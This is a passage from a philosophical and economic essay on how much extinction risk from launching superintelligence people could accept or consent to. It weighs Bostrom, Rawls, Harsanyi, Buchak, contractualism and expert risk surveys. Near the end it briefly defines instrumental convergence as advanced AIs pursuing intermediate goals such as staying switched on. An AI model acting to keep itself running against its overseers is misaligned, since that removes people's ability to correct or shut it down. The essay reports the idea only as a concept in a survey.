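
*u*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/40),

where *t* is the number of years she has left. Forty years then have a utility of 0.63, and 1,400 years have a utility of almost exactly 1, the most that any lifespan can have. She should favour a launch only if 1 − *x* is greater than 0.63, so the highest risk she should accept falls from 97% to about 37%. If success would add only 20 years, it falls from 33% to 19%.

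Bostrom uses a much gentler curve, based on research in health economics. Applied to the same 40 and 1,400 years, it lowers the limit only to about 93%. Those studies are the best evidence available, but their participants were presumably thinking about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows how much a person would value her thousandth year.

### Four people behind the veil

The choice between Harsanyi's rule and maximin can matter even more than the shape of the curve. Suppose a society has four people with 1, 20, 50 and 89 years left to live, an average of 40. If they build superintelligence, there is a 90% chance that they will all live another 1,400 years and a 10% chance that they will all die immediately.

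Harsanyi's chooser has a one in four chance of being each of these people. If she values every year equally, she compares an expected 40 years without superintelligence to 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 years with it, so she chooses to build it. With the flattening curve, her expected utility is 0.51 without it and 0.90 with it, so she still chooses to build it, and she would accept any risk up to about 49%. This limit is higher than the 37% for someone who is sure of having 40 years, because she might turn out to be the person with only one year to lose.

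People who follow maximin get different answers depending on what they compare. If they compare whole outcomes, the worst result of building is that everyone dies today, while the worst result of not building is that one person dies next year and the others die later. They would therefore refuse to build, even if the chance of failure were one in a billion.

They could compare individual positions instead. If they build, somebody might die today, and if they don't, somebody will die in a year. They would again refuse, but only to secure one more year for one person. In the real world some people will die today whatever anyone decides, so the two worst positions are equally bad and maximin alone gives no answer. Rawls suggested breaking such ties by looking at the next-worst position. In our example the person in that position would have 20 years without superintelligence and none after a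 failed launch, so the four would refuse.

They get the opposite answer if they compare each person's prospects before the launch. The person with one year left has the worst prospects without superintelligence, and building it would give her a 90% chance of 1,400 years. If they cared only about improving the worst prospects, they would build it. Bostrom makes a related argument that giving extra weight to the worse off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

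Rawls could not easily make this comparison, because it requires a figure for the chance of success. Harsanyi would have objected to Rawls's approach for another reason. He imagined two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer, with enough antibiotic for only one of them. If we always had to help the worse-off person, we would give the cancer patient a few extra months and let the other patient die. It is similarly hard to believe that a woman with a year to live should settle the question for three people who have much more to lose.

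People can also give extra weight to the worst outcomes without ignoring the others, as the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows. In our example, such people might build at a 10% risk and refuse at 30%.

### Trading safety for growth

Bostrom's simple model is about living longer, but people might also take risks to become richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. A planner who cares equally about everyone has to decide how long people should use it. She is in much the same position as Harsanyi's chooser, except that everyone in this model has the same income.

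Jones compares the value of a year of life with what a person consumes in a year. In the United States the figures are roughly $250,000 and $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI would raise consumption by 10% and carry a 1% chance of losing everything. The planner should therefore continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility.

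With a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The planner would then let people use the AI for 40 years, until they were 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, utility has an upper limit, and each doubling of consumption closes half the remaining gap to that limit. The planner would then stop after four and a half years, when people were 57% richer and had faced a 4% risk of extinction. On these figures, a life with infinite wealth would be only a sixth better than an average American's life today, so it would not be worth a single gamble with more than a 14% chance of extinction.

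Small changes in the risk matter as much as changes in curvature. If each year of use carried a 2% risk instead of 1%, the planner should stop using the AI once a year of life was worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six times as much, so she would not use the AI at all, even with a curvature of 1.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a single gamble at the moment when AI takes over the running of the economy. In one case, consumption grows by 30% a year if the AI's goals match those of humans, and everyone dies immediately if they don't. Without a takeover, consumption keeps growing at 1.75% a year and AI poses no danger. The planner gives each year 3% less weight than the year before. The table compares the highest risk she would accept with the total risk that Jones's planner would choose to run if each year of AI use carried a 1% chance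 of extinction.

| Curvature of utility | Jones | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | – | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 33% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 2% | – |

Growiec and Prettner's text gives 0.0028% for a curvature of 1.5, but their results table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.

The two models address slightly different questions, but most of the thousands-fold gap between their answers for a curvature of 2 comes from where each sets the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Jones's figures imply that Americans consume about seven times that level. Working backwards from Growiec and Prettner's results gives a ratio of about 47,000, which puts people so close to the highest possible utility that growth can add almost nothing. With Jones's ratio, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a risk of about 8%.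 The 0.001% is therefore weak evidence that people behind a veil of ignorance would refuse almost any risk.

Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature above 1, in line with most estimates of how individuals behave. However, they caution that nobody knows whether the curvature that describes how people spread their spending over time also describes how much extinction risk humanity should accept. How carefully someone saves for retirement, for example, does not show what chance of extinction she would accept for a higher income.

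They also describe a "Rawlsian" version of their model, in which only the consumption of the worst-off person counts. A planner in this version still multiplies everything by the probability that humanity survives. She uses maximin to share out consumption but not to decide what risks to take, so she could accept a chance of extinction that Rawls's choosers would refuse.

The case for caution is weaker if AI makes people live longer as well as making them richer. Jones finds that a planner may then accept large risks even when extra consumption is worth little to her, because another healthy decade adds far more to a comfortable life than a fourth television does. Bostrom's high limits depend on whether AI would extend life as much as he assumes, and soon enough to help people alive now.

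### Killing some people to benefit others

An ugly implication of the simple launch rule is that it can justify killing most people to give the rest much longer lives. Average life expectancy is the same whether everyone faces a 97% chance of death or 97% of people are certain to die, and Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Suppose a company could give 3% of humanity another 1,400 years of life by killing everybody else today. Critics have pointed out that anyone who relied on the rule alone would have to approve, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. A flattening utility curve makes the numbers less extreme, but with the curve above, the rule would still justify killing 36% of people for the sake of the other 64%.

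Bostrom has replied that killing a random part of the population may be different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. He adds that the killings would leave people with very unequal lives, whereas a launch would give everyone the same fate. Both points are reasonable, but neither difference affects the average, so anyone who relies on them has to admit that a high average is not enough to justify a risk. The distinction between killing and allowing is also a better defense for a government that leaves companies alone than for the companies, since they would be building the system that killed people.

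Rawls complained that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons by treating everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one individual. Harsanyi's chooser does this when she treats other people's deaths as a chance that she herself will die. A patient may risk her life in an operation to live longer, and she is the one who gains if it succeeds, but the 97% would get nothing in return for their deaths.

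If 97% of people were killed, the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild, but a failed launch would leave nobody to do so. People who care even a little about humanity's future therefore have a reason to think that a 97% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 97% of people.

### People who do not exist yet

The launch rule ignores future people. Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that many living people care about them. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but only among people who are already alive. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they may want an earlier one for hers, so he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. But if she also wants humanity to continue after her death, she has another reason to wait, which her grandchildren's concern for her does not cancel.

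How long it is worth waiting depends most on whether future people count. Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that if they do, even a very long delay can be worthwhile, provided it makes humanity's survival more likely. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, but that only humanity's survival matters. The only reason not to keep waiting is then that something else might destroy humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, people should wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%. By then more than a third of the people alive today would have died, and a defender of an earlier launch can fairly object that this is a great deal to ask of them.

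It is hard to include future people behind the veil, because the decision affects whether they will exist. Rawls's choosers don't know which generation they belong to, but anyone in a later generation will know that humanity survived every earlier gamble. Harsanyi's average also doesn't fall merely because fewer people are born. If a failed launch prevented billions of lives of average welfare, the average would be lower only because the people alive at the time died early. Those who think the loss of future generations would itself be a tragedy need another way to explain why.

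### What the surgeon has to ask

Bostrom mentions several things that a heart patient would consider before an operation, including her tolerance for risk and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. The patient weighs these things for herself, but in Bostrom's models a single decision-maker weighs them for everyone, using average figures. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He does not ask for unanimity, and admits that requiring it would amount to a ban. Majority agreement would still differ from consent in medicine, where each patient decides for herself whether to have the operation.

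The analogy works best for people who are already seriously ill, such as a heart patient with a few months to live. Most people alive today are more like a healthy woman of 30 whose surgeon offers her an operation that will either stop her ageing or kill her and her family. She might accept it at a 1% risk, or refuse it at any risk. Another woman of the same age might decide differently at the same odds without either of them making a mistake, so the surgeon would have to ask them both.

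## Can one answer stand for people with different stakes and attitudes to risk?

A company cannot launch superintelligence for only some people, the way a surgeon can operate on only some patients. A single decision therefore has to cover people who stand to gain and lose very different amounts, and who differ in how willing they are to take risks.

Suppose a launch would give everyone 20 extra years of life if it succeeded and kill everyone if it failed. The 20 years are only an illustration, since nobody knows what a launch would add. For someone with the average 40 years left, Bostrom's launch rule allows a risk of up to 33%. An 80-year-old man with eight years left would have 28 after a successful launch, so launching raises his life expectancy if the risk is below 20/28, or about 71%. A student with 55 years left would have 75, so her limit is 20/75, or about 27%. At a risk of 50%, launching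 would raise his life expectancy from 8 years to 14 and cut hers from 55 to 37.5.

If success brought a much larger benefit, such as another 1,400 years of life, their limits would nearly match, at 99% for him and 96% for her. But with the flattening utility curve, on which later years count for less, the same benefit gives limits of 82% for him and 25% for her.

Wealth also affects the limit. If the student is poor and success would also make her life twice as good, her limit rises from 27% to 63%. Bostrom notes that although poor countries have younger populations, their people still have slightly fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, which he takes as another reason for an early launch. This argument depends on the benefits reaching people in poor countries. If the student lives in a country where nobody can afford the new treatments, the launch puts her at risk of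 dying without offering her any benefit, so her limit is zero. Bostrom recognises that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but leaves that question aside.

People's limits can converge if they care about each other. If the student is the old man's granddaughter, and each cares about the other's years as much as their own, together they have 63 years left without a launch and 103 after a successful one. Both would then accept a risk of up to 39%. If the student instead cares as much about humanity's survival as about 50 years of her own life, and thinks humanity is safe without AI, her limit falls from 27% to 16%.

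Giving priority to whoever is worse off may not settle the matter, because it is unclear who that is. The old man has fewer years left, but he has already had 80. Bostrom rejects the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer than that is no great gain. That view would favour the student and a later launch. He rejects it partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them consistently underestimated this reluctance.

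### The same stakes, a different answer

Two people with the same stakes can still disagree about which risks to take. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma (2022) describes a patient who must choose between a treatment that will certainly shorten her life by two years and one with a 10% chance of shortening it by 18. The second shortens her life by 1.8 years on average, so someone who only wanted to maximise her life expectancy would choose it. But a patient who values every year equally might still prefer to give up two years rather than risk losing 18, and it is hard to say what mistake she has made.

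Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, sets out a theory that allows both choices, called risk-weighted expected utility. Ordinary expected utility can be worked out by starting with the worse outcome, which a person is sure to do at least as well as, and adding the gain from the better outcome multiplied by its probability, *p*. Buchak lets each person put her own weight, *r*(*p*), on that gain:

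value = worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome).

A person for whom *r*(*p*) = *p* maximises expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², she is cautious, and gives a 50% chance of a benefit only 25% of the weight she gives a guaranteed one. If *r*(*p*) = √*p*, she is bold, and gives the same chance about 71%. Someone who gave weight only to guaranteed benefits would be following maximin.

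For a cautious person with 40 years left, a launch is a gamble between 0 and 60 years, which she values at *p*² × 60, where *p* is the chance of success. This is more than 40 only if *p* is above 82%, so the highest risk she should accept is about 18% instead of 33%. The table gives the limits for other people, still assuming that success adds 20 years.

| Years left | Cautious (*p*²) | Neutral (*p*) | Bold (√*p*) |
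|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47% | 71% | 92% |
| 40 | 18% | 33% | 56% |
| 55 | 14% | 27% | 46% |

These figures treat the years people have left as certain. This exaggerates how much cautious people should fear a launch, because life without superintelligence is also a gamble, and they will dislike that gamble too. Someone with an average of 40 years left may have an even chance of 10 years or 70. A cautious person would value that prospect at only 25 years (10 + 0.25 × 60). If a successful launch added 20 years in either case, her limit would rise from 18% to about 25%.

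Buchak thinks almost any risk function is coherent if it runs from 0 for an impossible benefit to 1 for a certain one and never falls as the benefit becomes more likely. But she doesn't think every coherent attitude is reasonable. A woman who never drives for fear of an accident is consistent, yet she gives the worst case too much weight. Buchak does not claim to know exactly where reasonable caution ends, and that limit matters a great deal for AI. Someone for whom *r*(*p*) = *p*¹⁰ would give a 90% chance of a benefit about a third of its full weight, and with 40 years left she would refuse any risk above 4%. Some people would call her timid, but others might think this is the right way to treat a gamble with everyone's life.

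### Choosing for a stranger

When we choose for other people, we often don't know their attitude to risk. In Buchak's example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure the pain of a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly ease a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks that someone choosing for him should use ice. Under her Risk Principle, we should choose as the person would if we know his attitude to risk, and otherwise assume that he has the most cautious reasonable attitude.

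She contrasts this with buying him ice cream, where most people's preference for chocolate over vanilla is some reason to buy him chocolate. When a sizeable minority would refuse to risk the heat, the fact that most people would risk it is no reason to risk it for him. By the same reasoning, even if a government knew that 60% of people would take the AI gamble, that would not justify taking it for somebody whose view it did not know.

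Buchak defends the rule by arguing that people who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification. If the heat leaves the man in agony, saying that he might have had a spasm is a poor excuse. The risk of that agony is a good excuse for using ice, even if the ice fails to help. But he is still owed some justification for missing out on the relief, which is why Buchak doesn't recommend maximin. If a pulled muscle were very unlikely, heat would be better.

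Buchak assumes that nobody could fault us for being too cautious on their behalf, within reason, but Thoma objects that Buchak does not explain why. A man who dies of cancer during a long pause in AI development might well fault the people who paused it, saying that they accepted a disaster for him to avoid one for others. Buchak has since argued that choosing for another person is like sharing out benefits among that person's possible future selves, with priority for the worst off. Thoma replies that this argument seems to require caution even when we know that the person would rather gamble.

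Other philosophers disagree about taking risks on behalf of vulnerable people. According to Thoma, Hecht would allow it if the gamble might lift the person to a minimally decent life, whereas Jonker thinks vulnerability is a strong reason for caution. A farmer's extreme poverty could therefore be a reason for a launch or against one.

Philosophers disagree about whether we have to follow a person's attitude to risk, even when we know it. Luc Bovens thinks we may choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, because we would be responsible if things went badly. Thoma points out that if the decision-maker really may choose which attitude to apply, it is unclear why he may not also take more risk than those people would. The head of an AI company could then claim a right to take risks with the lives of people he knew to be cautious.

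Thoma thinks the answer depends on what attitudes to risk are. In her example, a doctor gives a cautious patient the treatment with a 10% chance of shortening her life by 18 years, and she loses no years. If caution was merely her way of pursuing a long life, she got everything she wanted. If she also cared about being safe, the doctor deprived her of that safety even though she was lucky. Thoma finds the case for following people's attitudes to risk much weaker if they are merely ways of pursuing other things. A shopper who always picks the left-hand of two identical lettuces has no complaint if a friend picks the right-hand one for her.

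For many parents, refusing to gamble with their children's lives would be one of the deep commitments that Enoch thinks we should respect, rather than a habit of this kind. A policy that overrode it would therefore need a better defence than the fact that everyone survived.

When we may take a risk for someone who likes risks, Buchak does not say whether this is because we know they would take it or because they have agreed to it. The difference is crucial for consent. If knowledge is enough, a government could in principle find out people's attitudes to risk and act on them, but if agreement is required, no amount of information about people can replace it.

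A cautious default may not always favour preventing extinction. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen discusses an argument that such caution makes preventing extinction less important. If humanity survives, future people might suffer terribly, and someone choosing very cautiously for them might worry more about that than about their never existing. Mogensen criticises both the argument and the default to caution behind it.

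### When everyone prefers the worse policy

Even on the rare occasions when everyone prefers the same option, choosing it can cause trouble, as the philosopher Simon Blessenohl has shown. As Cibinel (2022) describes the dilemma in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, we sometimes have to choose between an option that everyone likes less and one that is sure to turn out worse.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose Nora is cautious and Leo is bold. A government must choose between two health programmes, whose results depend on a drug that has an even chance of working. The table shows how many extra years each person would live.

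| Programme | If the drug works | If the drug fails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nora 4, Leo 10 | Nora 4, Leo 0 |
| Second | Nora 10, Leo 6 | Nora 0, Leo 6 |

Nora prefers the first programme because she would rather have four years for certain than an even chance of ten. Leo also prefers it, because he would rather have an even chance of ten years than six for certain. But if the drug works, the second programme gives one of them ten years and the other six, while the first gives ten and four. If the drug fails, the second gives six and nothing, while the first gives four and nothing. Unless it matters who gets the extra years, the second programme is sure to turn out better, although both prefer the first.

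Cibinel (2024, *Welfare and autonomy under risk*) argues that if we respect people's attitudes to risk, we cannot judge results by welfare alone. One medicine will fully cure one of two patients, chosen by chance, and do nothing for the other. A second medicine will half cure both. Respecting the patients' attitudes means giving them the first medicine if both like to gamble and the second if both are cautious. We would then have to call the same unequal result better than two half cures in one case and worse in the other. Cibinel applies this argument only to rational people who share the same evidence, and people who disagree about AI do not share the same evidence.

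Giving everyone the same attitude to risk does not clearly solve the problem. Buchak applies her cautious default to people behind the veil of ignorance and concludes that society should give extra weight to the worse off without ignoring everybody else. This puts her between Harsanyi and Rawls, but Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, observes that her defence relies on a version of Harsanyi's assumption that people have an equal chance of being anyone. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that her method leads to some choices that rational people would unanimously oppose and others that guarantee a worse distribution.

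Blessenohl's dilemma is less of a problem for extinction risk. The dilemma arises in the example because the two programmes make different people gamble. A launch that either helps everyone or kills everyone would be better than waiting if it succeeded and worse if it failed, so neither choice is sure to be worse. The dilemma could still arise when governments decide how to share the benefits.

### Justifying a risk to each person

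The contractualist T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that we should act only on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare her complaint with the complaint any other single person would have if we chose differently. Contractualists do not add up gains and losses across people, so a million people's mild headaches cannot outweigh one person's death.

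Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. Some, including Frick (2015) in *Contractualism and social risk*, judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. Others judge it by how people end up. Consider a vaccine that protects children from a disease that often leaves them without the use of an arm, but that kills one child in a million. Beforehand, every child has better prospects with the vaccine, so none has a complaint. But if a country vaccinates ten million children, about ten will die, and each of them has a stronger complaint than a child who loses the use of an arm. Judging by outcomes would therefore rule out the vaccine, along with many ordinary activities, which threatens to bring back the problem of paralysis.

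Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and everyone has 40 years left and would gain 20 more if they survived. Each person can expect 54 years with the launch instead of 40 without it, so nobody who cares only about life expectancy has a complaint beforehand.

If we judge the launch by what people could complain about afterwards, the answer depends on how we count a complaint that may never arise. If the launch fails, each person loses 40 years, which is worse than missing out on 20. If we count that complaint in full, nobody may launch, even at a risk of one in a billion. If we multiply it by its 10% chance of arising, it comes to four years, against 18 for the 90% chance of gaining 20 years that people would miss without a launch. The launch is then permissible, and the highest permissible risk is 33%, the same as when we judge by people's prospects. The two versions can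 therefore give the same answer for a risk that everyone bears equally and that kills all or none.

The two versions give different answers if the launch is certain to kill a tenth of the population and nobody knows which tenth. Each person's prospects are the same as before, so the first version still permits it. The second version forbids it, because about 830 million people will certainly die and we can no longer discount their complaints. Judging by outcomes can thus be stricter about killing a tenth of humanity than about a 10% chance of killing everyone. This ranking may seem the wrong way round, because it gives extinction no extra weight for preventing future people, who cannot complain if they are never born.

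Judging a risk by each person's prospects can also give odd results. Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, imagines a change in the climate that will either ruin the tropics and benefit the far north and south, or do the reverse. Nobody's prospects need be worse beforehand, because everyone might gain, yet the world is certain to end up much worse. An AI system that enriched half the world's countries by ruining the other half could pass the same test if nobody knew beforehand which half would be ruined.

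*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a third version, which discounts complaints only for objective risk, not for our ignorance. Perry's argument about the toxin relies on a similar distinction. If it is already settled whether a finished AI system will behave safely or kill everyone, the 10% describes only what its makers don't know. Whether people could reject the launch might then depend on a fact that nobody could discover in time.

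Different stakes make the comparison harder. At a risk of 30%, the launch that adds 20 years would raise the old man's life expectancy by 11.6 years and lower the student's by 2.5, so his complaint against waiting is stronger than hers against launching. Above 39%, hers is stronger. But contractualists compare one person with one other, so the number of people on each side makes no difference. At 38%, one old man's gain of 9.4 years would outweigh a loss of 8.5 years for each of a billion students. Most people would probably think the number of students should count for something.

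It is also unclear whose attitude to risk should count. If a policy had to be acceptable to each person given her own attitude to risk, the most risk-averse person could veto it. Thoma reports that Scharding considers this unworkable and proposes that a public risk is justifiable if someone with the average attitude would accept it. This standard is usable, but someone whose caution is above average but not unreasonable could say that nobody had justified the risk to her.

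### Is there a risk that everyone could accept?

If everyone got 20 more years, the old man and the student would both gain from a launch with a risk below 14%, under any of the three attitudes in the table. With a risk between 14% and 92%, any decision would go against somebody's interests as they see them. The range that suits everyone shrinks if we count more cautious attitudes as reasonable. If the student's risk function were *p*¹⁰, her limit would be 3%. With the same function, it would rise to 28% if she expected 1,400 years and valued them all equally, but stay at 3% if their value flattened out as in the earlier example.

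So people with different attitudes to risk may still all accept some range of risk, but that range may end well below the 10% that the median AI researcher gave. If the launch would leave some people with none of the benefits, there is no level of risk that everyone has reason to accept. Someone who would get none of the benefits, and who cares only about her own prospects, has no reason to accept any risk, however bold she is.

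Developers would have to compensate those people first, most obviously by guaranteeing them the treatments before the launch. They would also owe something to young people whose lives are already good. To break even at a 30% risk, the student would need a success worth about 24 extra years instead of 20, and at 50% she would need 55. Some of this compensation could be money or better public services, but she would receive anything due after the launch only if she survived, so developers would have to promise more of it or provide it in advance.

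If governments waited instead, they would owe the most to the old and the sick. The man with eight years left would probably not live through a ten-year pause. Nobody could promise him the 20 years he might have gained, but a government could spend more on treating his illness and give him earlier access to experimental drugs. He would at least be alive to receive this help and say whether he thought it was enough.

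## Who decides what fully informed people would agree to?

The old man and the student can each say whether they would accept a risk, but they probably know little about AI. A defender of AI development might therefore care less about their answers today than about what they would accept if they understood the technology, which somebody would have to work out.

Philosophers have studied a similar problem while trying to explain what makes something good for a person. The simplest theory is that something is good for her if she wants it, but people often want things because they are badly informed. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives the example of a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Defenders of full-information accounts hold that a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew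 all the relevant facts.

In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed counting only the desires that a person would keep after repeatedly and vividly picturing the relevant facts. A man who did this with the accident records might lose his dread of flying, but he would presumably still love his children. Peter Railton amended the idea in 1986 because learning a great deal can turn someone into a very different person. Shemmer (2011) points out in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that an uneducated labourer who learned mathematics might come to love difficult problems, but they would be of little use to him as he is now. Railton therefore asked what the informed labourer, looking back at his actual situation, would want his actual self to want.

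These theories are about what benefits people, so they cannot show that anyone has agreed to anything. But a defender who claims that informed people would accept AI risk has to imagine a very similar adviser and faces the same difficulties.

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), Enoch argues that people who think our desires make things good have no reason to prefer improved desires to the ones we have. By comparison, we change the battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading made it that time, the watch could never be wrong and we would have no reason to improve it. Sobel replies that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what she is choosing, which seems a good enough reason to prefer her informed desires, for example when she is choosing a husband.

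Enoch's comparison is more troubling for consent. A doctor who thinks his patient has misunderstood an operation should explain it and ask her again, not correct her answer himself.

### Trying out every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. To know whether a life would suit her, a person often has to know what living it is like, so her fully informed self would need to have experienced every life open to her. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, describes two ways she might do this. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all, or forget each one before starting the next.

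If she remembers her earlier lives, they will affect how she experiences the later ones. Someone who has already been a film star will not experience life in a remote village as a villager does. If she forgets them, she can experience each life properly, but she will judge it by the standards she has while living it. The film star and the villager may each pity the other, and somebody still has to decide between their judgements.

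Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. Norlin (1995), a review of her article, illustrates it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity to them. A person who could fully appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubted that people would care what a fully informed version of themselves wanted. A man who lacks empathy may be unmoved to hear that a more empathetic version of himself would be kinder to his friends, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it because an imaginary chocolate-lover would.

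Neither Rosati nor Sobel proves that no one can be informed enough to give useful advice. Norlin thinks Rosati raises hard problems but doesn't show that a fully informed adviser is impossible, and adds that a theory could require only what a person is capable of knowing. Gwern replies to Sobel that the adviser need not be infallible. We compare careers and cities without living every possible life, and we can sometimes admit that two lives are incomparable.

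This more modest adviser could help with many choices, but the choice about AI is unusually hard for her. She would have to compare a normal lifespan with one of 1,400 years, which nobody has lived, or with life in a society run by machines. Someone might be a very different person after her first three centuries, so we would have to decide whether to consult her when she has 40 years left or after she has enjoyed 300 and wants more.

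### The order and the wording

How people get their information also matters. Sobel describes a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers would cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste did not always spoil the same flavour.

A person who hears about extinction and then about a cure for cancer may feel differently from one who hears about them in the opposite order, because a description of extinction is hard to put out of mind. We could inform half of a group in each order and compare the results, but if the two halves disagreed, we would not know which had been informed correctly.

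Even the wording of a single fact can change people's choices. In 1982 the physician Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered a longer life on average but carried some risk of immediate death. When the researchers gave the chances of surviving, 18% chose radiation. When they gave the same information as chances of dying, 44% did. Experienced doctors were just as susceptible as patients, so medical knowledge apparently did not protect them.

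Information can also change people in ways that the evidence permits but does not require. Shemmer imagines that someone's informed self undergoes a religious conversion and wants his actual self to convert too. Converting may be reasonable for the informed self but unreasonable for the actual one. Similarly, a year of reading about AI might turn one accountant into an enthusiast and another into a campaigner for a ban, without either making a mistake. Shemmer suggests that an informed self should give only advice that he could justify, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust, because any other advice would be an imposition.

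### Facts that nobody has

A more basic difficulty is deciding what fully informed people would know about AI. If they knew everything, they would know how a launch was going to turn out. They would all reject a launch that was going to kill them, and most would probably welcome one that was going to cure their diseases, but they would not be accepting a risk in either case. To find out what risk people would accept, we have to imagine them knowing only the available evidence, and someone then has to tell them how likely a catastrophe is.

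Experts disagree about existential risk from AI, and giving them more facts about today's AI might not help. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments made by guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. They compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 82% reached contradictory conclusions. The two sides differed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts.

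For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that people will develop countermeasures to dangerous AI, as they have for earlier technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, argued that keeping a superintelligence safe for ever would be like writing the most complex software in history without a bug. Both regarded human extinction as unacceptable. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the result suggests that a person could learn everything now known about AI and still not know whom to believe.

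Experts' views also differ by profession. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they may be unable to control. Field also asked the experts to rate the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

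The least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Understanding the arguments for AI risk may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them. The most worried experts knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so each side can accuse the other of being uninformed. About 10% of the people Field invited replied, and most of the ten or so safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the differences between professions are only suggestive.

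### Two honest advisers

An adviser can choose from several estimates of the risk from AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, but the mean of the 1,321 answers was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. When AI Impacts asked another group about the chance of such a disaster resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%, even though that is only one way it could happen.

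The 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues reported in 2026 covers catastrophes much smaller than extinction, so it doesn't show that experts have become more worried. Hurricane Katrina alone did enough damage to pass the study's threshold of $100 billion. An adviser who quoted 21.5% as the chance of extinction would be misinforming people. The experts also assumed that governments and companies would add no new safeguards. They saw one another's ratings and reasons between rounds and could revise their own, which may have corrected some misunderstandings. But as Saeri and colleagues point out, the figures summarise experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies.

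Honest advisers can still reach opposite verdicts. The student in the earlier example has 55 years left and would gain 20 more from a successful launch. If she is cautious in Buchak's sense and gives a chance *p* of a benefit a weight of *p*², she would value the launch at *p*² × 75 years and accept it only if this came to more than 55.

| Chance of extinction the adviser assumes | Value of the launch to her | Adviser's verdict |
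|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.5 years | She would accept |
| 5% | 67.7 years | She would accept |
| 16.2% | 52.7 years | She would refuse |
| 20% | 48 years | She would refuse |

The adviser who assumes 1% and the one who assumes 20% agree about what the student values and how cautious she is. Neither has deceived her, yet they disagree about whether she would consent if she were informed. Two advisers could disagree even after reading the same survey, if one used the median from 2023 and the other used the mean.

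She might combine their estimates. If she trusted the 1% and the 20% equally, she would put the risk at 10.5% and accept, since her limit is about 14%. But if she gave the pessimist more than about 70% of the weight, she would refuse. Her answer then depends on how much she trusts each adviser, and we can't work out how much she should trust them, however much we know about her values.

Some people would give the same answer whether the risk was 1% or 20%. The old man with eight years left would accept either risk, even if he were as cautious as the student, and a father who would never gamble with his children's lives would refuse both. Disagreement about the odds matters for people whose highest acceptable risk falls between the two estimates, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

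### Choosing an adviser

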